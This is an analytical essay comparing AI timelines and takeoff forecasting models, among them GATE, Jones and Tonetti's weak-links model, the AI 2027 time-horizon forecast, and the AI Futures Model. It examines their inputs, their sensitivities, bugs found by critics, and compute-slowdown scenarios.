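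Benzell would also have replaced the planner with a savings rate that the user sets. Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can affect saving by running deficits. Both economists pointed out that no permitted combination of inputs produces a future without a surge in growth within a few years. Users can therefore explore when a surge happens under GATE's assumptions, but not test whether one happens.

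One of Benzell's proposals was to divide training compute by five, because the leading companies duplicate each other's work. This would change little, since a factor of five is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or less than a year of growth at the rate Epoch has measured. Benzell also guessed that the delay might be only a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought its forecasts were too slow. *Comments from Ryan* reports that the scenario built from 95th-percentile inputs was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt called some of the assumptions about research "fatal" because they effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people. Better AI can do more tasks in GATE, but it doesn't do research itself because research progress depends only on money.

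Potlogea and Ho concede part of this point. A software intelligence explosion in the usual sense can't happen in GATE, because a rapid jump in software efficiency would require the whole economy to grow by about 1,000% a year. GATE leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, which would make growth faster, as Fradkin also observed.

Greenblatt asked whether including the compute for running AI changed the results. It does change the thresholds, since longer thinking lowers the training run needed at every level of automation by 2.5 orders of magnitude. But at the maximum thinking time, one digital worker on the hardest task would need 10^29 operations a year, ten times the world's supply at the start of the simulation. The planner would pay for that only after making compute far cheaper.

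*GATE* also lists obstacles that could delay full automation without affecting the early surge. The model has no limit on training data. It also leaves out the time chips need to exchange information, which could severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with the full 10,000-fold software gain, a run of 10^34 effective operations takes 10^30 physical ones, which is within that range.

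### A model in which weak links restrain growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model in which, as in GATE, tasks are complements and machines gradually take them over. They call the tasks that hold back output weak links. Their forecasts are much lower than GATE's, so complementary tasks alone can't explain the difference.

According to a summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for about half of past growth in the American economy. It works gradually, replacing people, whose productivity on a given task rises slowly, with machines that improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labor costs.

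The model predicts modest gains for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites its forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Even the fastest scenario, in which technology everywhere improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches only 13% growth by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper, Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come sooner.

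Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. In GATE, automating 30% of tasks is enough for growth above 20% a year. Much of this disagreement could come from the pace of automation. In the calculation above, raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% gives 23% annual growth if it takes two years and 4.2% if it takes ten. GATE gets its pace from compute growth under an unusually decisive planner, while Jones and Tonetti fit theirs to an economy in which automation has taken generations.

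The historical approach avoids GATE's implausible start, but it can't easily capture a technology that spreads much faster than earlier machines did. Its estimates are also unsettled. In the February 2026 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), capital productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than other sources of productivity combined. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti compare capital productivity with labor productivity alone, task by task, and put the difference at three points or more.

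## The AI 2027 forecast and inputs that barely move the date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company fully automates its coding in March 2027. About a year later the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The timelines forecast behind the scenario extrapolates AI's time horizon until it is long enough for the milestone, whereas the models in the previous sections start from a compute requirement. In almost half of the forecast model's runs, today's time horizon makes very little difference to the date, although one would expect it to matter a lot.

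### The time-horizon model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which the group adopted later.

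The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in parentheses. Horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
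| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

The remaining 10% goes to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The 15 minutes and the 10% reduction are single values with no range.

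The current horizon is METR's measurement of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and the 3.5 months it found from 2024 onward. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects reliably could automate large coding efforts. He raised the threshold to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were often not experts and didn't know the codebase.

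With the median inputs, an AI's time horizon must double 16.3 times to grow from 15 minutes to 10 years. This takes 73 months if every doubling lasts 4.5 months, and 37 months if the first lasts 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic add four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough.

The model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It assumes that algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024, and speeds up that half by a factor that rises from about 1.1 now to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. By rough calculation, this cuts the totals to about 40 months with exponential growth and 21 months with superexponential growth. Companies' internal systems are also about a month ahead of their public ones, so the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028 in the first case and around the end of 2026 in the second. Lifland's published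 median for this model, August 2027, is between these dates.

Lifland gave more weight to another method, which starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. His medians for the gaps add up to 42.5 months, 18 of them for the time horizon gap. This method gave a forecast of December 2028.

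### Changing the starting horizon

Peter Johnson, who examined the published code, ran the superexponential cases with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours. The arrival dates hardly changed across this roughly millionfold range.

The reason is a geometric series. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

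If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), where T is the length of the first. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The first ten doublings take 65% of that time and the first twenty take 88%, so a much shorter starting horizon adds many doublings but little time. The table gives the years until the horizon reaches ten years, before any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

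| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 12.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Research speed-ups then shrink the differences in the last column by about half.

The required horizon also matters less when growth is superexponential. Varying it across Lifland's range, from one month to 1,200 years, moves the forecast date by 13 months, compared with 62 months under exponential growth.

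The full model is more sensitive to the starting horizon than Johnson's test suggests, because that test left out the exponential runs. When another reader started the full model at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date stayed in 2026 but the median moved to 2035, a large change, as Lifland pointed out. The median moved this far because superexponential runs make up only 45% of Lifland's total. Nearly all of them finish early, so the overall median falls at roughly the 9th percentile of the other runs, which do depend on the starting horizon. If he had given superexponential growth 55%, the median would have fallen among the runs that barely depend on the starting horizon, and would have stayed before about 2030 even with a start of 15 nanoseconds.

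### titotal's critique and the reply

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in June 2025, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. titotal argued that Lifland and Jurkovic had shown at most that growth might speed up, not that it follows a curve that must reach infinity within a few years. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon, while the other was still at a few months.

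titotal also objected that the 10% had no range, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. The series bears this out. With the other medians fixed, shortening each doubling by 5% instead of 10% puts the ten-year horizon 51 months away, and shortening it by 15% puts it 28 months away. That 23-month swing is about twice the effect of Johnson's millionfold change in the starting horizon.

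When titotal ran the model backward, the model implied that AI had multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. Johnson added that using the recent speed-up in METR's data to support both the superexponential curve and the research multiplier would count it twice.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, traced the backward result to a bug in how the code raised the research multiplier over time. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, with a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

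The forecasters gave two arguments for the superexponential curve. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if developers can reach that point with a finite amount of compute, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than going from one minute to two. These arguments make some acceleration plausible but don't establish when it would happen. The second is also weak evidence for acceleration at horizons of minutes or hours, where the April model already applied the full 10%.

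titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid relying on some view of timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is betting on how long the career will last. Data alone can't settle the question, so every forecaster has to estimate some inputs by judgment, and he thought that a flawed model combined with judgment was better than judgment alone. He considered his the least bad model available.

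This is a good defense of publishing the model, and the corrections that followed support it. It's a weaker defense of the date, because readers could easily have taken the forecast for an extrapolation of METR's measurements, when it depended heavily on a judgment about the curve's shape. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted part of this criticism and added a disclaimer. Even readers who opened the code could miss how the curve behaved. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing the full extent of the problem.

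In an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he had set the 10% crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable, and that the model had overstated the effect of AI-assisted research. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data and get an infinite horizon in 2045 instead. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them would extrapolate the same way. The successor model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did.

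### Why an input can have little effect

Growth that reaches infinity in finite time is only one reason why an input might barely move a date.

Calibration can cancel the effect of changing an input. GATE sets the constant θ so that its research formula reproduces today's growth rate. If a user doubles the starting level of software efficiency, θ rises to compensate. The growth rate afterward depends only on how far efficiency has risen since the start, so the starting level has no effect on the forecast, however uncertain it is.

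The modeler may also have tested too narrow a range. Lifland and Jurkovic treated RE-Bench as solved at a score of 1.5 and assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. They reported that the leveling-off point didn't matter much, since moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. But if scores leveled off below 1.5, AI would never solve the benchmark. They later qualified their claim with the words "within this range". The fitted curve had no direct effect on the simulation, because the forecasters entered their own dates for solving RE-Bench after looking at the curve.

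In May 2025 Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a range, and the median moved by only about a month, because draws above and below 10% largely offset each other. The input still matters, since moving its central value to 5% or 15% would change the date by about a year.

Some inputs barely move the date because they take effect too late or run into a limit. Lifland also revised the expected growth of compute and research staff in May 2025, and neither revision changed the median of the time-horizon model. In the original forecast, both slowed only from about 2028 or 2029, when many of the simulation runs that determine the median have already finished. The same revisions added two and four months to the median of the RE-Bench method, which is about a year later. The spending ceiling in Cotra's model cancels the effect of faster spending growth.

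### A robust finding or a defect

The spending result in Cotra's model is informative because the ceiling represents a real limit on what developers can pay. Someone who doubts the result can dispute that limit.

The 45-month limit in the AI 2027 model is different because it comes entirely from multiplying an estimated doubling time by ten. The model was supposed to measure how far AI is from a superhuman coder, so it is a warning sign that this distance hardly affects the forecast date.

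Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that the test was unfair because it changed the starting horizon but not the doubling time, which depends on it. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, a much shorter horizon should also double more slowly. They recommended shifting the whole curve, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon. Starting from 15 milliseconds, the first doubling would then take two years, and the ten-year horizon would be 19 years away. Starting from 4 hours, the first doubling would take three months, and the ten-year horizon would be 1.8 years away.

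With the shift, Johnson's range moves the date by more than 17 years, compared with less than one year without it and 7.5 years under exponential growth. The starting horizon therefore matters a lot under the model's logic, and the forecast was insensitive to it because of how the code implemented that logic. In May 2025 Lifland partly fixed this by making superexponential growth more likely to begin as the horizon gets longer.

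For errors of realistic size, the starting horizon is a minor input. If METR's 15 minutes were wrong by a factor of two, the curve would shift by about five months, and less once AI speeds up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo were probably right that giving the starting horizon a range would have changed little. Starting the model at an unrealistic 15 nanoseconds exposed the assumption that was setting the date, which varying the horizon by a factor of two would not have done.

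## The AI Futures Model and the growth of coding ability

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a successor to its AI 2027 forecast. The new model still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It then estimates when developers will reach that amount and how quickly they would go on to superintelligence. The forecast date still depends heavily on whether the trend is superexponential. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, partly to avoid relying on that input.

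### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

METR's data pair each AI's time horizon with a release date. To pair each horizon with an amount of effective compute instead, the modelers estimate how effective compute would have grown over the same period if people had done all the research. They then extend the relationship between time horizon and effective compute until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, and take the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

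This lets the trend speed up or slow down when its causes change. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Each doubling then requires a third of an order of magnitude more effective compute. If the growth rate of effective compute later halves, the horizon will double every eight months, and if AI-assisted research doubles that rate, the horizon will double every two months.

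The requirement depends on the current doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the doubling difficulty growth factor. This factor is the effective compute each doubling takes, divided by what the previous doubling took. When the factor is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and when it is below 1, the growth is superexponential.

The forecasters disagree most about the horizon. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was one year of work at 80% reliability, while Eli Lifland's was 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of the difference to Kokotajlo's view that an Automated Coder can be less reliable. The two also count time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel.

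### How automation feeds back into research

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The modelers fit the curve to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, and make it reach 100% at the required level of effective compute. By default the curve would level off at 105%, because a curve that levels off at exactly 100% never reaches 100%.

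The AI Futures Model treats coding tasks as complements, with a substitution parameter of −2. Under the formula from Davidson's model, automating half of them multiplies coding labor by at most 2.8. Extra coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of this multiplier, giving 1.7.

The model then combines coding labor with the computation that developers use for experiments. The two are slight complements (ρ is about −0.15), so a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for its experiments. The modelers' 90% range for how much its research would speed up is 2 to about 200 times.

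The last factor is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It multiplies the value of the experiments a company runs. The resulting research effort improves software, though each improvement makes the next one harder. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves the AI's taste.

This is a weaker feedback loop than the one in the AI 2027 forecast. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the older milestone, the superhuman coder, became five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI before that milestone, and about one to counting the computation used for experiments. It attributes only about one year to changes in the time-horizon inputs and other estimates, and the last year to slower projected growth in computation and staff.

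### What moves the date of the Automated Coder

The model has 33 inputs. The developers ran a basic sensitivity analysis and made the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website, based on their effects on both the Automated Coder's date and the later takeoff. The Automated Coder's date is most sensitive to the three inputs that set the requirement. The table lists published tests of these three inputs and one test that a reader ran on the website.

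| Inputs used | Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, December 2025 | exponential instead of superexponential growth | 2034 instead of 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's, December 2025 | exponential growth with a 4-month doubling time | 2030 |
| Website defaults | exponential growth | 2042 |
| METR's test | growth factor varied | 2028 to 2049 |
| Kokotajlo's, April 2026 | doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October instead of June 2028 |
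| Kokotajlo's, April 2026 | the same, with a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |

The 21-year range comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the growth factor precisely.

The two April changes account for almost all of the disagreement between the forecasters about this milestone. Making both changes moves Kokotajlo's date to within a month of November 2029, the date from Lifland's own medians. The longer doubling time adds about 15% to the remaining time, close to the 12.5% that the arrival formula gives. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years takes seven more doublings, which would add 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model it adds only 14 months, because later doublings take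 less effective compute and AI is speeding up research by then.

Under exponential growth, both sources of help are weaker. Kokotajlo's December inputs set the required horizon at three years, and raising it to 125 years adds more than five doublings, each as hard as the last. Many of them would fall in the 2030s, when growth in physical computation is slowing in the model. This probably explains part of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2034 and the dates in the 2040s that others got from the same change.

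As in the AI 2027 model, small changes in the growth factor have large effects. At a factor of 0.95, the 18 or so doublings from one hour to 125 years require as much progress as 12 doublings like the first, and at 0.9 they require as much as 8.5. Yet after four doublings at a factor of 0.95, the progress needed for a doubling has fallen by only 19%, which would be hard to detect in noisy measurements.

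### Research taste and the takeoff

The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at research taste. Lifland calls this "by far the most important parameter for takeoff", citing the analysis page on the model's website. In April, Kokotajlo estimated this rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value with Kokotajlo's other settings lengthens the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

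Research taste has little effect on the date when coding is automated. AI at first outperforms only the weakest researchers in judgment, so using it barely raises a company's average taste. After coding is automated, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. Choosing better experiments is then the main way to speed up research without more computation.

The group tests this with a thought experiment in which AI does all the research and only its taste improves. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^m, and that each doubling of software efficiency means that researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep up the same pace. If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than the research gets harder, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of research speed then takes

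2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. With the December medians, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and progress slows. In 38% of the simulations, though, doublings get faster.

By rough arithmetic, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's estimates of the rate fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Since m is proportional to the rate, raising the rate from 2.1 to 3.0 raises m to 0.354, and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. In August, after seeing P-Zero Research's unpublished evaluation of AI's research judgment, Lifland raised the rate to 2.3 and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 times to 4 times. With these new values, the same arithmetic has each doubling taking about 7% longer than the last, close to the point where progress stops slowing down.

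Other inputs can make the takeoff last more than six years, including how much a tenfold cut in experiment computation would slow research and how good the first Automated Coder's taste is. In the August version, the company must train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which rules out some of the fastest takeoffs.

### Why the forecasters wanted other methods

The main argument for the superexponential curve is still that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who prefers the exponential must define the horizon differently, which would also change the horizon an Automated Coder needs. He therefore doubts that the other inputs should stay fixed in the test that gave 2034.

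A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might reach 10,000 years but would never be infinite. This is a fair objection to the curve's endpoint, but the forecast date depends on the curve's shape before then, which the objection doesn't settle.

The data don't settle whether the horizon's growth is superexponential either. Growth has sped up since 2024, as it would on a superexponential curve, but Kokotajlo leaned against that explanation because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, and companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Companies can't keep scaling it at that pace once it uses most of their training computation, so he expected growth to fall back toward its long-run rate.

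METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest systems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a 50% success horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo warned in December that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more.

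The model in Kwa's note has eight inputs and does not use the time horizon. It links effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. AI that does a share f of the tasks multiplies research labor by 1/(1 − f), the smallest gain in Davidson's model. Kwa's model leaves out superexponential growth, research taste and complete automation, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

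The inputs that delay that date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for that growth is roughly 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The median date moves past 2036 only if the growth needed exceeds 37-fold or improvements get harder to find very quickly. The split of research between labor and computation matters little, because both are growing fast.

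Kwa's result suggests that the superexponential curve isn't needed to get a date in the early 2030s. Forecasters still have to guess how automation depends on effective compute, which Kwa names as one of the two main uncertainties, along with how to measure algorithmic progress.

### Coding uplift and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to set the effective compute for an Automated Coder. They did so because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree strongly about the superexponential curve, which can lead to vastly different dates.

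The modelers' preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. They enter this doubling time and today's uplift into the full model, which finds the curve of automated tasks that matches both and calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks.

The revenue method fits a curve between the annual revenue of the leading AI developer and AI capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then extends the curve to the revenue the forecasters expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use five to seven times a year as the current rate of revenue growth. The method's weakness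 is that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company uses to serve customers.

The revenue target has little effect in an earlier and simpler calculation. In December the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. A target ten times lower would bring the date forward by only 1.6 years, whereas the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic had seen would bring it forward by more than two.

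### The uplift arithmetic

Lifland and colleagues also give a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. If the gain doubles at a steady rate, the time to an Automated Coder is

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives about 21 months after August 2026, in the spring of 2028. The table shows the effect of changing these inputs one at a time.

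| Current uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The target of 32 is the full model's median, and raising the target to that level adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity to the target is the method's main advantage over time horizons, for which forecasters' targets differ by a factor of 125. The full model's date is also less sensitive to whether growth is superexponential, because the gain grows nearly exponentially until the Automated Coder is close, when it starts to double faster.

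The uncertainty is then in the current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 more than doubles the wait. Small differences matter most near 1 because the doubling applies to the gain above 1. Raising the starting uplift from 1.04 to 1.2 multiplies the gain by five and shortens the wait by almost a year, while raising it from 2 to 4 triples the gain and shortens the wait by eight months.

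The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Heavy users of its coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25 in September 2025, and a survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, grew 12-fold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly.

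Kokotajlo argues that employees' exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has been getting much worse. That holds if they overstated the gain by the same proportion in both surveys, but the surveys covered different groups and averaged the answers differently. If the first figure was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2, the gain grew only fourfold, and the same correction gives a doubling time of about six months. The wait would then be about 27 months instead of 21.

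A speed-up may also be a poor stand-in for replacement. One reader of the August update pointed out that a company whose AI multiplies its engineers' output still gets nothing if it fires them all. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work and people do the last 5%. The full model avoids this problem by letting the curve of automated tasks pass 100%, but it levels off at 105%, an assumption Kwa calls "somewhat arbitrary". The target uplift may therefore be less certain than the small gap between 20 and 32 suggests.

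### Whether three agreeing methods are independent

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. He was struck that the methods agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident in the forecast.

The three methods use different data, so an error in METR's task set wouldn't affect the revenue figures. But one person chose the inputs for all three and already had a view of when the Automated Coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

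Such close agreement among the three methods is a reason for caution. In the table above, the uplift method alone can give anything from 13 to 44 months with defensible inputs. Methods this uncertain would normally disagree by a year or more even if all were sound, so a shared prior guess explains the agreement at least as well as three accurate methods would.

The three methods set the requirement differently but share most of the model, including the projections of computation and staff and the feedback from automation. Their agreement therefore can't reveal a mistake in how fast developers approach the requirement. Such a mistake can be large, since the December corrections to the treatment of automation and experiment computation moved the date by about three years.

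Kokotajlo's fourth method compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method is more informative than another set of guesses because it uses events since the scenario's publication. But the same group wrote and graded the scenario, and the grades include an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which overlaps with the uplift method.

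A better test would have different people choose each method's inputs without seeing the others' dates, or would apply each method to the data available a year earlier. Kwa considered testing the simpler model on data from before 2026 but judged it probably infeasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, new evidence on AI's contribution to research moved the forecasts of all the group's authors. They now expect AI that can replace all human researchers, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027.

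## Spending ceilings and slower growth in compute

The AI Futures Project's three methods use the same projection of how much computation developers will buy. Every compute-based model needs such a projection, and because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever, every modeler has to decide what will slow the growth in spending.

### How the models limit spending

| Model | What limits compute | When the limit takes effect |
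|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One training run costs at most 1% of the largest country's GDP | about 2042 |
| Direct Approach | One training run costs at most a set share of world output | around 2030 |
| Davidson | One training run uses at most a set share of the world's chips | when the run reaches that share |
| GATE | No ceiling, but chips cost more the faster the planner buys them | from the first year |
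| AI Futures Model | The projected supply of computation grows more slowly | mainly in the 2030s |

The date for the Direct Approach is a rough calculation from its central values. Epoch AI's range for the share of world output spent on a single training run comes to about $16 billion at the low end, $165 billion in the middle and $1.7 trillion at the high end. For comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing for all purposes in 2025.

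The ceiling takes effect gradually. If the trend calls for spending S and the ceiling is M, developers spend

M × (1 − e^(−S/M))

Developers spend 95% of the trend value when that value is a tenth of the ceiling, and 63% when it equals the ceiling.

A spending ceiling affects the forecast only if developers reach it before they reach the compute requirement. After that, effective compute grows only through cheaper chips and better algorithms. If the ceiling is ten times lower, developers then have one order of magnitude less compute, which takes 1/h years to make up, where h is the yearly growth from chips and algorithms in orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model h is about 0.25, so a tenfold lower ceiling delays any milestone beyond the ceiling by about four years and does not delay milestones well short of it.

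### The compute-slowdown study

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker asked in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* what would happen to METR's time-horizon trend if OpenAI's computation grew more slowly. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also take computation. Over time this gives

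growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

Here ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute, and r is the returns to research. Whitfill and his colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI.

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at a fixed multiple of that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result requires ε to stay constant, which the researchers infer from the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025.

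They checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. The line showed signs of flattening at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

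Whitfill and his colleagues used the same framework to estimate algorithmic progress. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then removed the growth due to physical compute. Their estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch's threefold, but the 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses a series of OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, built from the organization's tax filings and Epoch's data. The series covers training and experiments but excludes compute used to serve customers. The forecast extends it to 2030 with OpenAI's own projections, as reported in the press, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterward. On this path, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

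| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

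### What happens if algorithms don't need more compute

Models in one family share their algorithms, so the check with Llama and Qwen can show the effect of extra training compute but not what produces better algorithms. It therefore doesn't test the most important assumption. The estimate of 3.5-fold progress doesn't depend on that assumption either.

In an appendix, the researchers let algorithms depend on research staff as well as experiments. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is this small only because staff grow so much more slowly than compute. In the same formula, research labor growing about 2.25-fold a year would fully offset the slowdown's effect on algorithms. AI that does research could plausibly supply that much extra labor.

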